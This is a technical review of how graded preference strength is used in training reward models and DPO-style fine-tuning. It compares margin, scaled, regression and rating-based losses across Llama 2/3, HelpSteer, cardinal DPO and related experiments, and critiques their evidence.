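The losses also respond differently to mistakes. If the model scores the worse response in a "much better" pair 3 points higher, the pull is 1.0 with a margin and 2.9 with scaling. A margin's pull never exceeds 1, so a single wrong label does more damage under scaling. Wang and colleagues argue that scaling is still more robust overall, because annotators make more mistakes about slight preferences, and scaling gives those the least weight.

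Suppose three annotators say that answer A is slightly better and a fourth says that B is much better. Training on all four labels with the plain loss, which ignores the grades, gives A a lead of 1.1. Scaling counts the fourth label as three votes, so it produces a tie, as does regression. The margin loss gives A a lead of 1.7, more than the plain loss does. Each slight preference pushes A's lead up towards the margin for that grade, while the limit on each label's pull keeps the dissenter from counting for more than one person.

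### Llama 2's margins

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe how Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models. They collected over a million comparisons and asked annotators to grade each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". They then tested two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each version put a new pair in the right order:

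| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most with pairs that the model already ranked most accurately. Large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on "significantly better" pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on "negligibly better" ones. Average accuracy rose by only half a point or less. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches. Even if the test set included all 14,000, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, though the error in the difference between versions should be smaller because all versions were tested on the same pairs.

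Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is reasonable, because a mistake about a large difference does more harm than a mistake about a negligible one. The large margins gave the highest accuracy on clearly different responses.

But margins also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, and the split was sharper with large margins. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can produce wide gaps for many pairs by clustering good responses at high scores and poor ones at low scores.

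Touvron and colleagues warn that RL algorithms can be sensitive to such changes. If every gap had grown by the same factor, the developer could compensate by increasing $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ can correct for a split into two clusters.

### Why Llama 3 dropped them

Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin improved results less as the amount of data grew.

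Meta still used preference strength. Annotators graded every preference on four levels, and the developers trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". They discarded the rest because the responses were too similar. This filtering amounts to a scaled loss with a weight of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the bottom two.

The filter may also help explain why margins stopped being useful. With only the top two grades left, Llama 2's large margins would be 3 and 2, so they would mostly act like one fixed margin.

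### The comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same human labels, using 6,766 training pairs and margins equal to the grades. They started either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a version of it that they had first trained by regression to predict helpfulness ratings. Their test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response:

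| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before any training on graded preferences. Further training with the plain loss lowered the score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and the scaled loss raised it by 0.7 points.

Scaling the loss gave the highest score from both starting points, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates and up to four checkpoints per run, then reported the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench itself, so the reported scores partly reflect luck. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the top score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, and more than half of the gain over the ratings model disappeared.

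The results also vary by task. Starting from the chat model, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on mathematics and coding. The margin loss was best on safety and worst on difficult chat. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 may have been too large, since Llama 2's small margins did about as well on average as its large ones.

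The comparison also doesn't show that information about preference strength caused the improvement. Giving some pairs more weight could help or hurt for other reasons. A control with shuffled grades, like the shuffled response times in the ResponseRank experiments, would distinguish between these explanations.

#### Ratings as an alternative

The ratings model predicts each response's helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, rather than the difference between two responses, so a developer can interpret a single score and discard every response below a certain level. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards between about −34 and 3 on RewardBench. A reward of −15 didn't indicate a response's quality on its own, because a response with that reward was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one.

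Regression is sensitive to this difference in scale. When Wang and colleagues trained a scaled Bradley–Terry model further on ratings, it scored 92.2, below the 93.0 for a model trained on ratings alone. They suggest that the initial errors were very large because the model's rewards were far outside the ratings' range of 0 to 4.

They also replaced the graded preferences with rating gaps. Starting from the ratings model, the model trained with the scaled loss then scored 92.9 instead of 93.7. One would expect this drop if direct comparisons contain information that ratings don't, though the difference is again small.

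### Margins without human strength labels

Most preference datasets have no strength labels, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair, they used the average reward gap across the ten models as the strength of the preference.

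This measure was good at finding doubtful labels. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the response the annotator had rejected higher. The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge the validation pairs. Its choices matched the original labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps.

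The measure helped less when used as a margin. On the strongest tenth of the data, adding the margin alone brought only minor improvements, which the researchers attribute to the large differences these pairs already had. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the benefit of margins as significant.

A margin taken from ordinary reward models' scores adds no new human judgements of preference strength. The models learned those scores from annotators' choices, so the margin doesn't distinguish important improvements from obvious ones. It could still help by reducing the influence of bad labels. In one example about studying for a test, the models scored the annotator's chosen answer 5.9 below the rejected one. With a margin of −5.9, the gradient on the score difference would fall from 0.5 to 0.003 when the model being trained scores both answers equally, so the pair would have almost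 no effect on training.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used GPT-4 to grade a subset of the same Anthropic data in four categories. A reward model with margins based on these grades ranked 61.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 60.8% without them. This gain of 0.9 points is similar to some of the gains from human labels, but because the grades came from GPT-4, it isn't evidence of how strongly people felt. Using a better model helped much more, since a reward model based on Llama-7B-chat reached 71.7% without margins.

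They then tried a method that needs no grades. It calculates the average reward gap in each batch of training pairs and uses that average as the margin for every pair whose gap is smaller. On Anthropic's data, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points for a model with 410 million parameters but by only 0.3 for one with 7 billion. Since all the pairs that receive a margin get the same one, these gains can't come from recorded differences in preference strength. Tests of graded margins should therefore compare them with a fixed margin as well as with no margin.

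### Why the results disagree

The amount of data is one likely reason. Meta had over a million comparisons for Llama 2, while the HelpSteer2 comparison used fewer than 7,000. If a grade mainly helps a model learn which responses are clearly better, it should help most when there are few examples. Larger models may also need this help less, which would fit the pattern Qin and colleagues found with their batch margins. But no experiment here varies the amount of data while keeping the model, labels and loss the same, so the explanation based on data remains a guess.

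Label quality can matter as much as the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues trained with the scaled loss, starting from the ratings model, their score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 if they kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. It fell to 92.3 if they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar. A loss that works well on filtered grades could do badly on raw ones, especially if they include many wrong labels with high grades.

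The average gain in accuracy also depends on the share of test pairs with strong preferences. If margins improve accuracy by 1.6 points on those pairs and do nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.8 points when half the test pairs are strong and 0.16 when a tenth are. This share can change during a project. As Llama 2's chat models improved, annotators marked more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as significantly better, so there were fewer pairs on which margins could help.

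Accuracy also misses much of what strength labels could add, because it measures only whether the model ranks each pair correctly. A developer could instead check whether the model's reward gaps on new pairs increase with the human grades, and compare the policies trained on each reward model. Margins could improve the results of either test even if they barely improve accuracy.

### What developers do with the labels now

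Discarding the grades is still the most common practice, and no standard way of using them has emerged, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used the grades in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to train their conventional reward models with the scaled loss, starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They cited the comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to justify this loss, so their choice isn't independent evidence that the scaled loss works better. They also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it.

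## Fine-tuning a language model directly on preference strength

A developer who uses DPO never trains a separate reward model, so information about preference strength has to enter the loss that trains the policy. That loss depends on the implicit gap, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's:

$$\hat\Delta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

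A gap of 1 in a reward model is a difference between two scores, but in DPO it is a change in the language model's behaviour. When $\beta=0.1$, an implicit gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Responses are long, so a small change to each token can produce this factor. If the winner has 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each of them 3.4% more probable is enough. A strength label in DPO directly affects how far the policy moves on a pair, so the developer has to choose its units with care.

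### Four kinds of loss

Let $g$ be the recorded strength of a preference, such as a rating gap or a payment, in units of reward. The main variants of DPO use it in four ways:

| How strength enters | Loss for one pair | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| As a margin | $-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta-g)$ | DPO with an offset, Rating DPO |
| As a target for the gap | $\tfrac12(\hat\Delta-g)^2$ | Distilled DPO, cardinal DPO |
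| As a target for the probability of winning | Divergence between $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$ and $\sigma(g)$ | Reward-aware preference optimisation |
| As a second measurement | $-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)+(\hat\Delta-g)^2/2V$ | ML-RDPO |

Afra Amini and colleagues introduced DPO with an offset, or margin, in 2024. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the preference strengths in that work came from a reward model trained only on rankings of responses, so the strengths contained no new human judgements. The loss also works with human grades, and Khorasani and colleagues tested it with an offset of 0.75 per grade.

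**Regression.** Distilled DPO (Fisch et al., 2024) and Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO have the same formula, but Fisch and colleagues distilled a reward model's scores into the policy, while Whitfill and Slocum asked people what each improvement was worth. An older method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), also uses a squared loss, but its target is an implicit reward gap of ½ for every pair. IPO is therefore a useful control, because any advantage of cardinal DPO over it would have to come from the differences between labels rather than the shape of the loss.

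**Matching probabilities.** Nvidia used reward-aware preference optimisation for Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 language model. The loss treats the implicit gap $\hat\Delta$ and the rating gap $g$ as log-odds and penalises the divergence between the corresponding probabilities. In the form that Viano and colleagues give, the pull on the implicit gap is $p(1-p)(g-\hat\Delta)$, where $p=\sigma(\hat\Delta)$. This is the regression pull multiplied by a factor that is at most ¼ and approaches zero when the policy strongly favours either response. If the implicit gap is 8 and the rating gap is 1, the pull towards 1 is only 0.002, so training barely corrects a large overshoot. Viano and colleagues found the method hard to tune and attribute this to a lack of smoothness in the loss.

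Some methods, such as MAPPO, don't fit the table. MAPPO keeps the DPO loss but multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by the rating gap. If the gap is 0.2, lowering the rejected response's probability reduces the loss by only a fifth as much. This makes sense when both responses are good, because the developer has little reason to teach the model to avoid the rejected one.

### Deriving Rating DPO

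Viano and colleagues derive Rating DPO by changing the RLHF objective. They assume each response has a rating $s(x,y)$ and an unknown reward $r(x,y)$ that explains the annotators' choices.

1. Add the rating to the reward, with a weight of $\beta/\beta_1$. The policy should then maximise the average of
$$r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}s(x,y)$$
minus the usual penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A developer who trusts the ratings more chooses a smaller $\beta_1$.
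2. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with the new total in place of the reward. It gives each response a probability proportional to
$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{s(x,y)/\beta_1}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$
and $Z(x)$ is now the sum of this product over all responses, which one divides by to get the probability itself.
3. Take logarithms and solve for the unknown reward:
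$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}s(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$
4. Put the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's into the Bradley–Terry loss. The terms with $Z(x)$ cancel, which leaves
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rating DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\hat\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\right).$$

The result is a margin loss that can count the same improvement twice, once from the comparisons and once from the ratings. Suppose people prefer one response 73% of the time, so its true lead is 1, and the rating gap is also 1. If $\beta=\beta_1$ and the developer has unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 2, twice the true lead.

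Ordinary DPO would reach the same policy with half the $\beta$. More generally, if the ratings match the true rewards, Rating DPO with unlimited data gives the same policy as DPO with a coefficient of $\beta\beta_1/(\beta+\beta_1)$. Accurate ratings can therefore help only when comparisons are limited, and Viano and colleagues prove tighter error bounds for that case. This equivalence also means that a test of Rating DPO should include DPO with a smaller $\beta$, because some of the benefit may come from letting the policy move further from the reference.

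### Deriving ML-RDPO

In ML-RDPO (the ML stands for maximum likelihood), the comparison and the rating gap are two noisy measurements of one reward gap, $\Delta$.

1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded winner wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$.
2. Assume that the rating gap $g$ equals $\Delta$ plus a normally distributed error with variance $V$. Its probability density is then proportional to $e^{-(g-\Delta)^2/2V}$.
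3. Assume that the two kinds of error are independent, so that the joint probability is the product of these expressions.
4. Take the negative logarithm and replace $\Delta$ with the implicit gap:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)+\frac{(g-\hat\Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distilled DPO loss with a weight of $1/V$. Since the terms are separate, a developer who has ratings for only some pairs can leave out the second term for the unrated pairs. Rating DPO doesn't allow this, because the rating gap is inside the logistic function.

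The assumption of independent errors is doubtful if one annotator supplied both labels. Someone who misreads a response will probably rate it wrongly and pick the wrong winner. If a dataset's winners are defined as the responses with higher ratings, the comparison adds no information beyond the ratings, but ML-RDPO still treats it as separate evidence.

The variance $V$ determines whether the rating or the comparison has more influence on the implicit gap. For a rating gap of 0.2, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of 0.56 if $V=1$, and at 0.20 if $V=0.01$. Viano and colleagues used $V=0.01$ in their main experiments. With this value, the comparison can raise the optimal gap for a rated pair by at most 0.01, so ML-RDPO is nearly the same as distilled DPO when every pair has a rating.

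### A weak preference under each loss

Suppose the policy's implicit gap on some pair is 1, but the rating gap is only 0.2. The table gives each loss's pull on the implicit gap, which is negative if the loss narrows it. The last column keeps the same implicit gap but uses a rating gap of 3. ML-RDPO has $V=1$.

| Loss | Pull, rating gap 0.2 | Pull, rating gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 0.27 |
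| Margin | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Regression | −0.80 | 2.00 |
| Matching probabilities | −0.16 | 0.39 |
| ML-RDPO | −0.53 | 2.27 |

The margin loss widens the gap slightly faster than ordinary DPO does, even though the gap is already five times the rating gap. Regression shrinks the gap towards 0.2.

Regression is appropriate if $g$ measures the size of the improvement, as an honest payment of 20 cents might. An implicit gap of 1 then means the policy has moved five times as far on this pair as the improvement justifies. The extra movement increases the divergence from the reference policy and may worsen answers to other prompts.

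A margin is right if $g$ is a lower bound on the gap. Because ratings have a ceiling, regression could shrink a correct gap between two excellent responses that scored 3.8 and 4.0 out of 4. Likewise, a developer who codes "much better" as 3 has no reason to punish a gap of 5. A margin can also be right if, as in Rating DPO, the rating gap is only one part of the total gap and the rest comes from the comparisons. But with only one comparison per pair, the final gap depends partly on when training stops. Viano and colleagues got better results on two of their models by adding a penalty that keeps the gap minus the margin within a fixed range.

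All of these losses depend only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so the loss is the same whether the winner's and loser's rewards are 0.5 and −0.5 or −1 and −2. In the second case, training has made both responses less probable than under the reference policy. This is a known side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. It is a problem if both responses were good, but we can't infer whether they were from the rating gap. Viano and colleagues leave the use of the individual ratings as an open question.

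### Tests with GPT-4's ratings

Viano and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. They then measured how often each trained model's answers beat GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The best method in each of the six tests was:

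| Starting model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward-aware preference optimisation | Rating DPO |
| Mistral-7B | ML-RDPO | Rating DPO |
| Zephyr-7B | ML-RDPO | Rating DPO |

Rating DPO came second or third in the tests it didn't win. When Viano and colleagues instead compared each trained model with its starting point and averaged over the three models, Rating DPO came first and ML-RDPO second. The methods that used only comparisons (DPO, IPO and SimPO) and the one that used only ratings (distilled DPO) did worse in every test. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response.

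The tests show that GPT-4's ratings can be useful in training. However, an AI system supplied the strength labels and another judged the results, so the tests don't directly show whether human strength labels help.

The settings also complicate the comparison. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of $\beta_1$ and $V$ on Zephyr-7B and used the best ones for the other models. The chosen $\beta_1$ was 0.1, the same as $\beta$, so Rating DPO with accurate ratings would be equivalent to DPO with $\beta=0.05$, whereas the DPO baseline used $\beta=0.1$. ML-RDPO's advantage over distilled DPO is also strange, given how similar the two losses are at $V=0.01$. Distilled DPO's learning rate was a tenth of the standard one, which Viano and colleagues say it needed to work well, so the training settings may explain more of its poor results than the missing comparisons do.

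### Three tests of cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum tested cardinal DPO against ordinary DPO in three settings, two of which used human labels.

#### Choosing between two models

In the first experiment, two models differ on only three prompts, so people can judge the models as a whole. Training adjusts only $\theta$, the weight on the first model in a mixture of the two, starting from an equal mixture. A labeller compares the responses to each prompt and says what each improvement is worth. She then says which model she prefers overall, and a method succeeds if it puts more weight on that model.

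Let $L=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. If each model always gives the same response to each prompt, the implicit gap is $\beta L$ on prompts where the first model is better and $-\beta L$ on the others. Ordinary DPO then puts more weight on whichever model wins more of the three prompts. Cardinal DPO minimises the sum of $(\beta L-w_i)^2$, where $w_i$ is the payment on prompt $i$, with a minus sign if the second model is better. The sum is smallest when $\beta L$ equals the average of the $w_i$, so cardinal DPO puts more weight on the model with the larger total payment.

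Adding up payments chose the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and counting wins did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either choice counts as right when the labeller has no preference, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

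The payments clearly helped, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The same person supplied the payments and the final verdict, and no neural network had to generalise from one prompt to another. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

#### Simulated labels

In the second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two scores, while ordinary DPO used only its sign. Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a Mistral-7B model with each method and used the same reward model to score new responses to 1,000 prompts. Cardinal DPO increased average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than ordinary DPO did. On held-out pairs, the methods ranked responses about equally well when the difference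 in reward was small, but cardinal DPO did better when it was large.

The reward model supplied noiseless labels and also scored the resulting policies, which gave an advantage to the policy trained on its exact scores. Part of the gain in reward might also come from moving further from the reference policy. Ruling this out would require comparing the two policies at equal divergence from the reference policy.

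#### Human labels

The third experiment used the same training procedure with the payments in CardinalPrefs. Most of the measures below are the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit reward, so guessing would give 50%:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
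| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum argue that cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall but gets the important ones right more often. The figures fit that pattern, though neither method does much better than guessing, and both do worse than guessing on substance. The style result may rest on very few pairs, since 66.7% and 55.6% are 6/9 and 5/9. On Arena-Hard, cardinal DPO won about 55% more often but lost at least 94% of the time. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely differed.

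The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. These are the shares of all pairs that each method ranked correctly, with the payment-weighted shares in brackets:

| $\beta$ | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% (47.2%) | 65.0% (75.6%) |
| 0.1 | 51.1% (52.8%) | 51.6% (56.7%) |
| 0.25 | 34.0% (22.8%) | 34.0% (28.2%) |

Cardinal DPO is never behind, but its advantage, which Whitfill and Slocum call robust, ranges from 15 points to nothing. An accuracy of 34% is hard to explain, since a model that had learned nothing should be right half the time. Unless the test set was tiny, something probably went wrong in the training or the evaluation. The experiment also changes both the labels and the shape of the loss, and it has no IPO baseline or control with shuffled payments to separate their effects.

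### Prompts that are harder to judge

In their variants of DPO, Khorasani and colleagues combine the scale $q(x)$ from their noise model, which is larger on prompts that are harder to judge, with a margin of $\tau k$, where $k$ is the human grade from 1 to 3 and $\tau$ is a constant. The scale can go in either of two places:

$$\text{advantage-only:}\quad -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta}{q(x)}-\tau k\right)\qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual:}\quad -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta-\tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

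Suppose an annotator marks a response as "better", so $k=2$, and let $\tau=1$. In the advantage-only version, the implicit gap has to reach 4 to clear the margin on a noisy prompt with $q=2$, but only 1 on a clear prompt with $q=0.5$. In the whole-residual version, the gap has to reach 2 on both prompts, and the scale affects only how hard training pushes. For a gap exactly at the margin, the push is 0.25 on the noisy prompt and 1 on the clear one.

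The right placement depends on what the grades mean. If "better" describes the size of the improvement, the required gap shouldn't depend on how hard the prompt is to judge, so the whole-residual version is right. If annotators use it to mean that the improvement is large compared with their own uncertainty, the advantage-only version is right. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that either loss gives the exact probability of each grade, since that would require the cutoffs between grades.

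### When margins identify the scale

Binary choices alone can't separate a prompt's rewards from its noise scale. Known margins sometimes can, and Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when they do. Take several comparisons for one prompt. Comparison $e$ has a winner $w_e$, a loser $l_e$ and a margin $m_e$, and its score in the whole-residual version is

$$t_e=\frac{r(w_e)-r(l_e)-m_e}{q}.$$

Suppose we know the scores and the margins, but not the rewards or the scale. The theorem says that they determine the scale and all the compared reward gaps if and only if no function $h$ satisfies

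$$m_e=h(w_e)-h(l_e)\quad\text{for every comparison.}$$

Such a function $h$ would give each response a number so that every margin $m_e$ equals $h(w_e)-h(l_e)$. This is a problem because the scores then don't determine the scale. For any positive $a$, replacing $q$ with $aq$ and $r$ with $ar+(1-a)h$ changes the top of the fraction to $a\,(r(w_e)-r(l_e)-m_e)$ and the bottom to $aq$, so every score stays the same even though the scale has changed. Conversely, if two different scales gave the same scores, we could solve for a function $h$ that fits all the margins.

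Take three responses, where $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, then $h(a)=2$, $h(b)=1$ and $h(c)=0$ fit them, and the scale remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist, because the first two margins would require the third to be 2. The unknown rewards then cancel and leave

$$t_{ab}+t_{bc}-t_{ac}=-\frac{m_{ab}+m_{bc}-m_{ac}}{q}=-\frac{1}{q}.$$

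For example, scores of 0.5, 0 and 1 give $-0.5$, so $q=2$.

Oddly, the theorem implies that strength labels can identify the scale only when they fail to add up, so ideal payments, which add up perfectly, can't identify it. But coarse grades often fail to add up because a grade like "slightly better" covers a range of strengths. The calculated scale would then depend on the numbers the developer assigned to the grades, and doubling those numbers would require different scores or a different $q$.

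The theorem rarely applies in practice. The scores aren't in the data, and one pair of responses with one grade can never satisfy the condition. Khorasani and colleagues found no suitable prompts in HelpSteer2 and only 12 among the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. In 11 of those 12, the same pair appeared with two different grades.

### Fitting the scale in five folds

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the scale by pooling information across prompts:

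1. Divide the training prompts into five groups, or folds.
2. Train five pilot policies with fixed margins, leaving out a different fold each time.
3. For every pair, calculate the implicit gap under the pilot that didn't train on that prompt.
4. Train a small network to predict $q(x)$ from a summary of the prompt. It minimises the whole-residual loss with the pilots' gaps held fixed, plus a penalty on scales far from 1. All scales must lie between ½ and 2, and their geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1.
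5. Freeze the scales and train the final policy.

The loss favours a smaller scale when a pilot's gap exceeds the margin and a larger one when it falls short. A large $q$ therefore marks prompts on which the pilots didn't reach the margins set by the human grades. Noisy labels could cause this, but so could difficult tasks or margins that are too large. Khorasani and colleagues accept that the fitted scale may not measure annotator noise. The scale could still be useful, because it gives less weight in training to preferences that the pilots couldn't predict.

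Response length also affects the implicit reward, which is a sum over the response's tokens. A long response can have a large implicit reward even if each token's probability has changed only slightly. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, prompts whose responses vary more in length get a larger scale even when nothing else differs. Their final method, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens. It also replaces $\beta$ with a larger coefficient, so that rewards stay about the same size for a response of typical length.

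### How much of the gain comes from strength?

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3's human grades. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 then compared each policy's responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. ULNM-DPO-WR won 68.0% of the time on 400 prompts and 65.3% on another 800. The second figure is better evidence because Khorasani and colleagues had selected this version while working with the first 400 prompts. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared the policies' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. After an adjustment for length, ULNM-DPO-WR won 21.6% of the time and ordinary DPO won 16.4%.

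The method adds strength margins, a learned scale and length normalisation to DPO. Four of the runs show how these work together. All four use the same margins, and each cell gives the win rate against DPO on the 800 prompts, followed by the AlpacaEval result:

| | Constant scale | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response rewards | 54.8%; 15.7% | 55.8%; 17.0% |
| Length-normalised rewards | 56.6%; 17.8% | 65.3%; 21.6% |

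The top left cell is DPO with only margins added, so it best measures what strength adds by itself. Its win rate of 54.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 51.4% to 58.2%, which just excludes a tie, but the interval for its improvement in average reward includes zero. On AlpacaEval it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. With a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, margins alone won 50.6% on the 800 prompts, which is no better than chance. DPO with an offset, which differs only in using smaller margins, won 52.8% with the larger model.

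The learned scale and length normalisation each add little on their own, but together they raise the win rate from 54.8% to 65.3%. When the two length-normalised policies were compared directly, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time. The top right cell isn't strictly comparable, because its scale came from pilots with 1 billion parameters.

Strength may still contribute to that combination, because the network learns the scale by comparing the pilots' gaps with the grades. Training the same method with the margins set to zero, or with the grades shuffled among the pairs, would test this. Khorasani and colleagues report no length-normalised run that differs only in lacking strength margins. The closest is SimPO, which normalises for length and uses no strength labels, but also has no reference policy. It won 58.9% of the time on the 800 prompts, more than any method with margins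 except ULNM-DPO-WR. With the smaller model on HelpSteer2, SimPO won 63.0% of the time and ULNM-DPO-WR 64.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The main comparisons also use a single training seed. They match the length of the final training run but not the total compute, because ULNM-DPO-WR first needs five pilot runs. Some baselines may have had poor settings. For example, β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training, won only 8.7% of the time against ordinary DPO and wrote responses more than twice as long.

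The choice of judge matters too. A high win rate on HelpSteer3 shows only that Skywork-Reward-V2 scored a policy's responses higher, not that people would prefer them. If Skywork's training data overlapped with HelpSteer, its scores would tend to favour whichever method fitted those labels most closely. It is some reassurance that ULNM-DPO-WR also came first on AlpacaEval, which used a different judge. But SimPO and DPO with fixed margins beat ordinary DPO under Skywork and lost to it on AlpacaEval, though the prompts and the adjustment for length also differed. The gains from strength margins alone are small enough that a change of evaluation can reverse them. Human judges could settle whether the grades help by comparing responses from policies trained with and without them, but neither Khorasani and colleagues nor Viano and colleagues ran that test.

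## How much data is saved and how stable the result is

Strength labels might let a developer reach the same result with fewer judgements, even if they barely improve the final model. The argument for this starts from the fact that a near-certain choice reveals little about the size of a reward gap.

### What one judgement is worth

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown number by its Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, let $\Delta$ be the reward gap and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the better response wins. The slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $1-p$ when the better response wins and $-p$ when it loses, so the information is

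$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

A rating gap with a normally distributed error of variance $V$ has information $1/V$, however large $\Delta$ is. With $n$ independent judgements, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\times\text{information}}$. To bring it down to 0.5, a developer needs these numbers of judgements:

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information in one choice | Choices needed | Ratings needed, $V=1$ | Ratings needed, $V=16$ |
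|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 | 4 | 64 |

Ratings are more efficient than choices at every gap if their variance is below 4. At a variance of 16, choices are more efficient at gaps below about 2.6. The value of ratings therefore depends on how noisy they are and how many pairs have large gaps. If most gaps in a dataset are below 1, a rating with $V=1$ is worth four or five choices rather than 150.

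These figures are for estimating the size of the gap. Learning only which response is better needs much less data, and the amount falls as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, a single choice gives the right order 99.3% of the time. At a gap of 1, a single choice is wrong 27% of the time, but the majority of eleven choices is wrong only 5% of the time. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) proves a similar result for policies. For any particular problem with clear gaps, the shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons $n$, although the worst-case shortfall across all possible problems shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A developer who only needs the best answer to each prompt therefore has little to gain from ratings.

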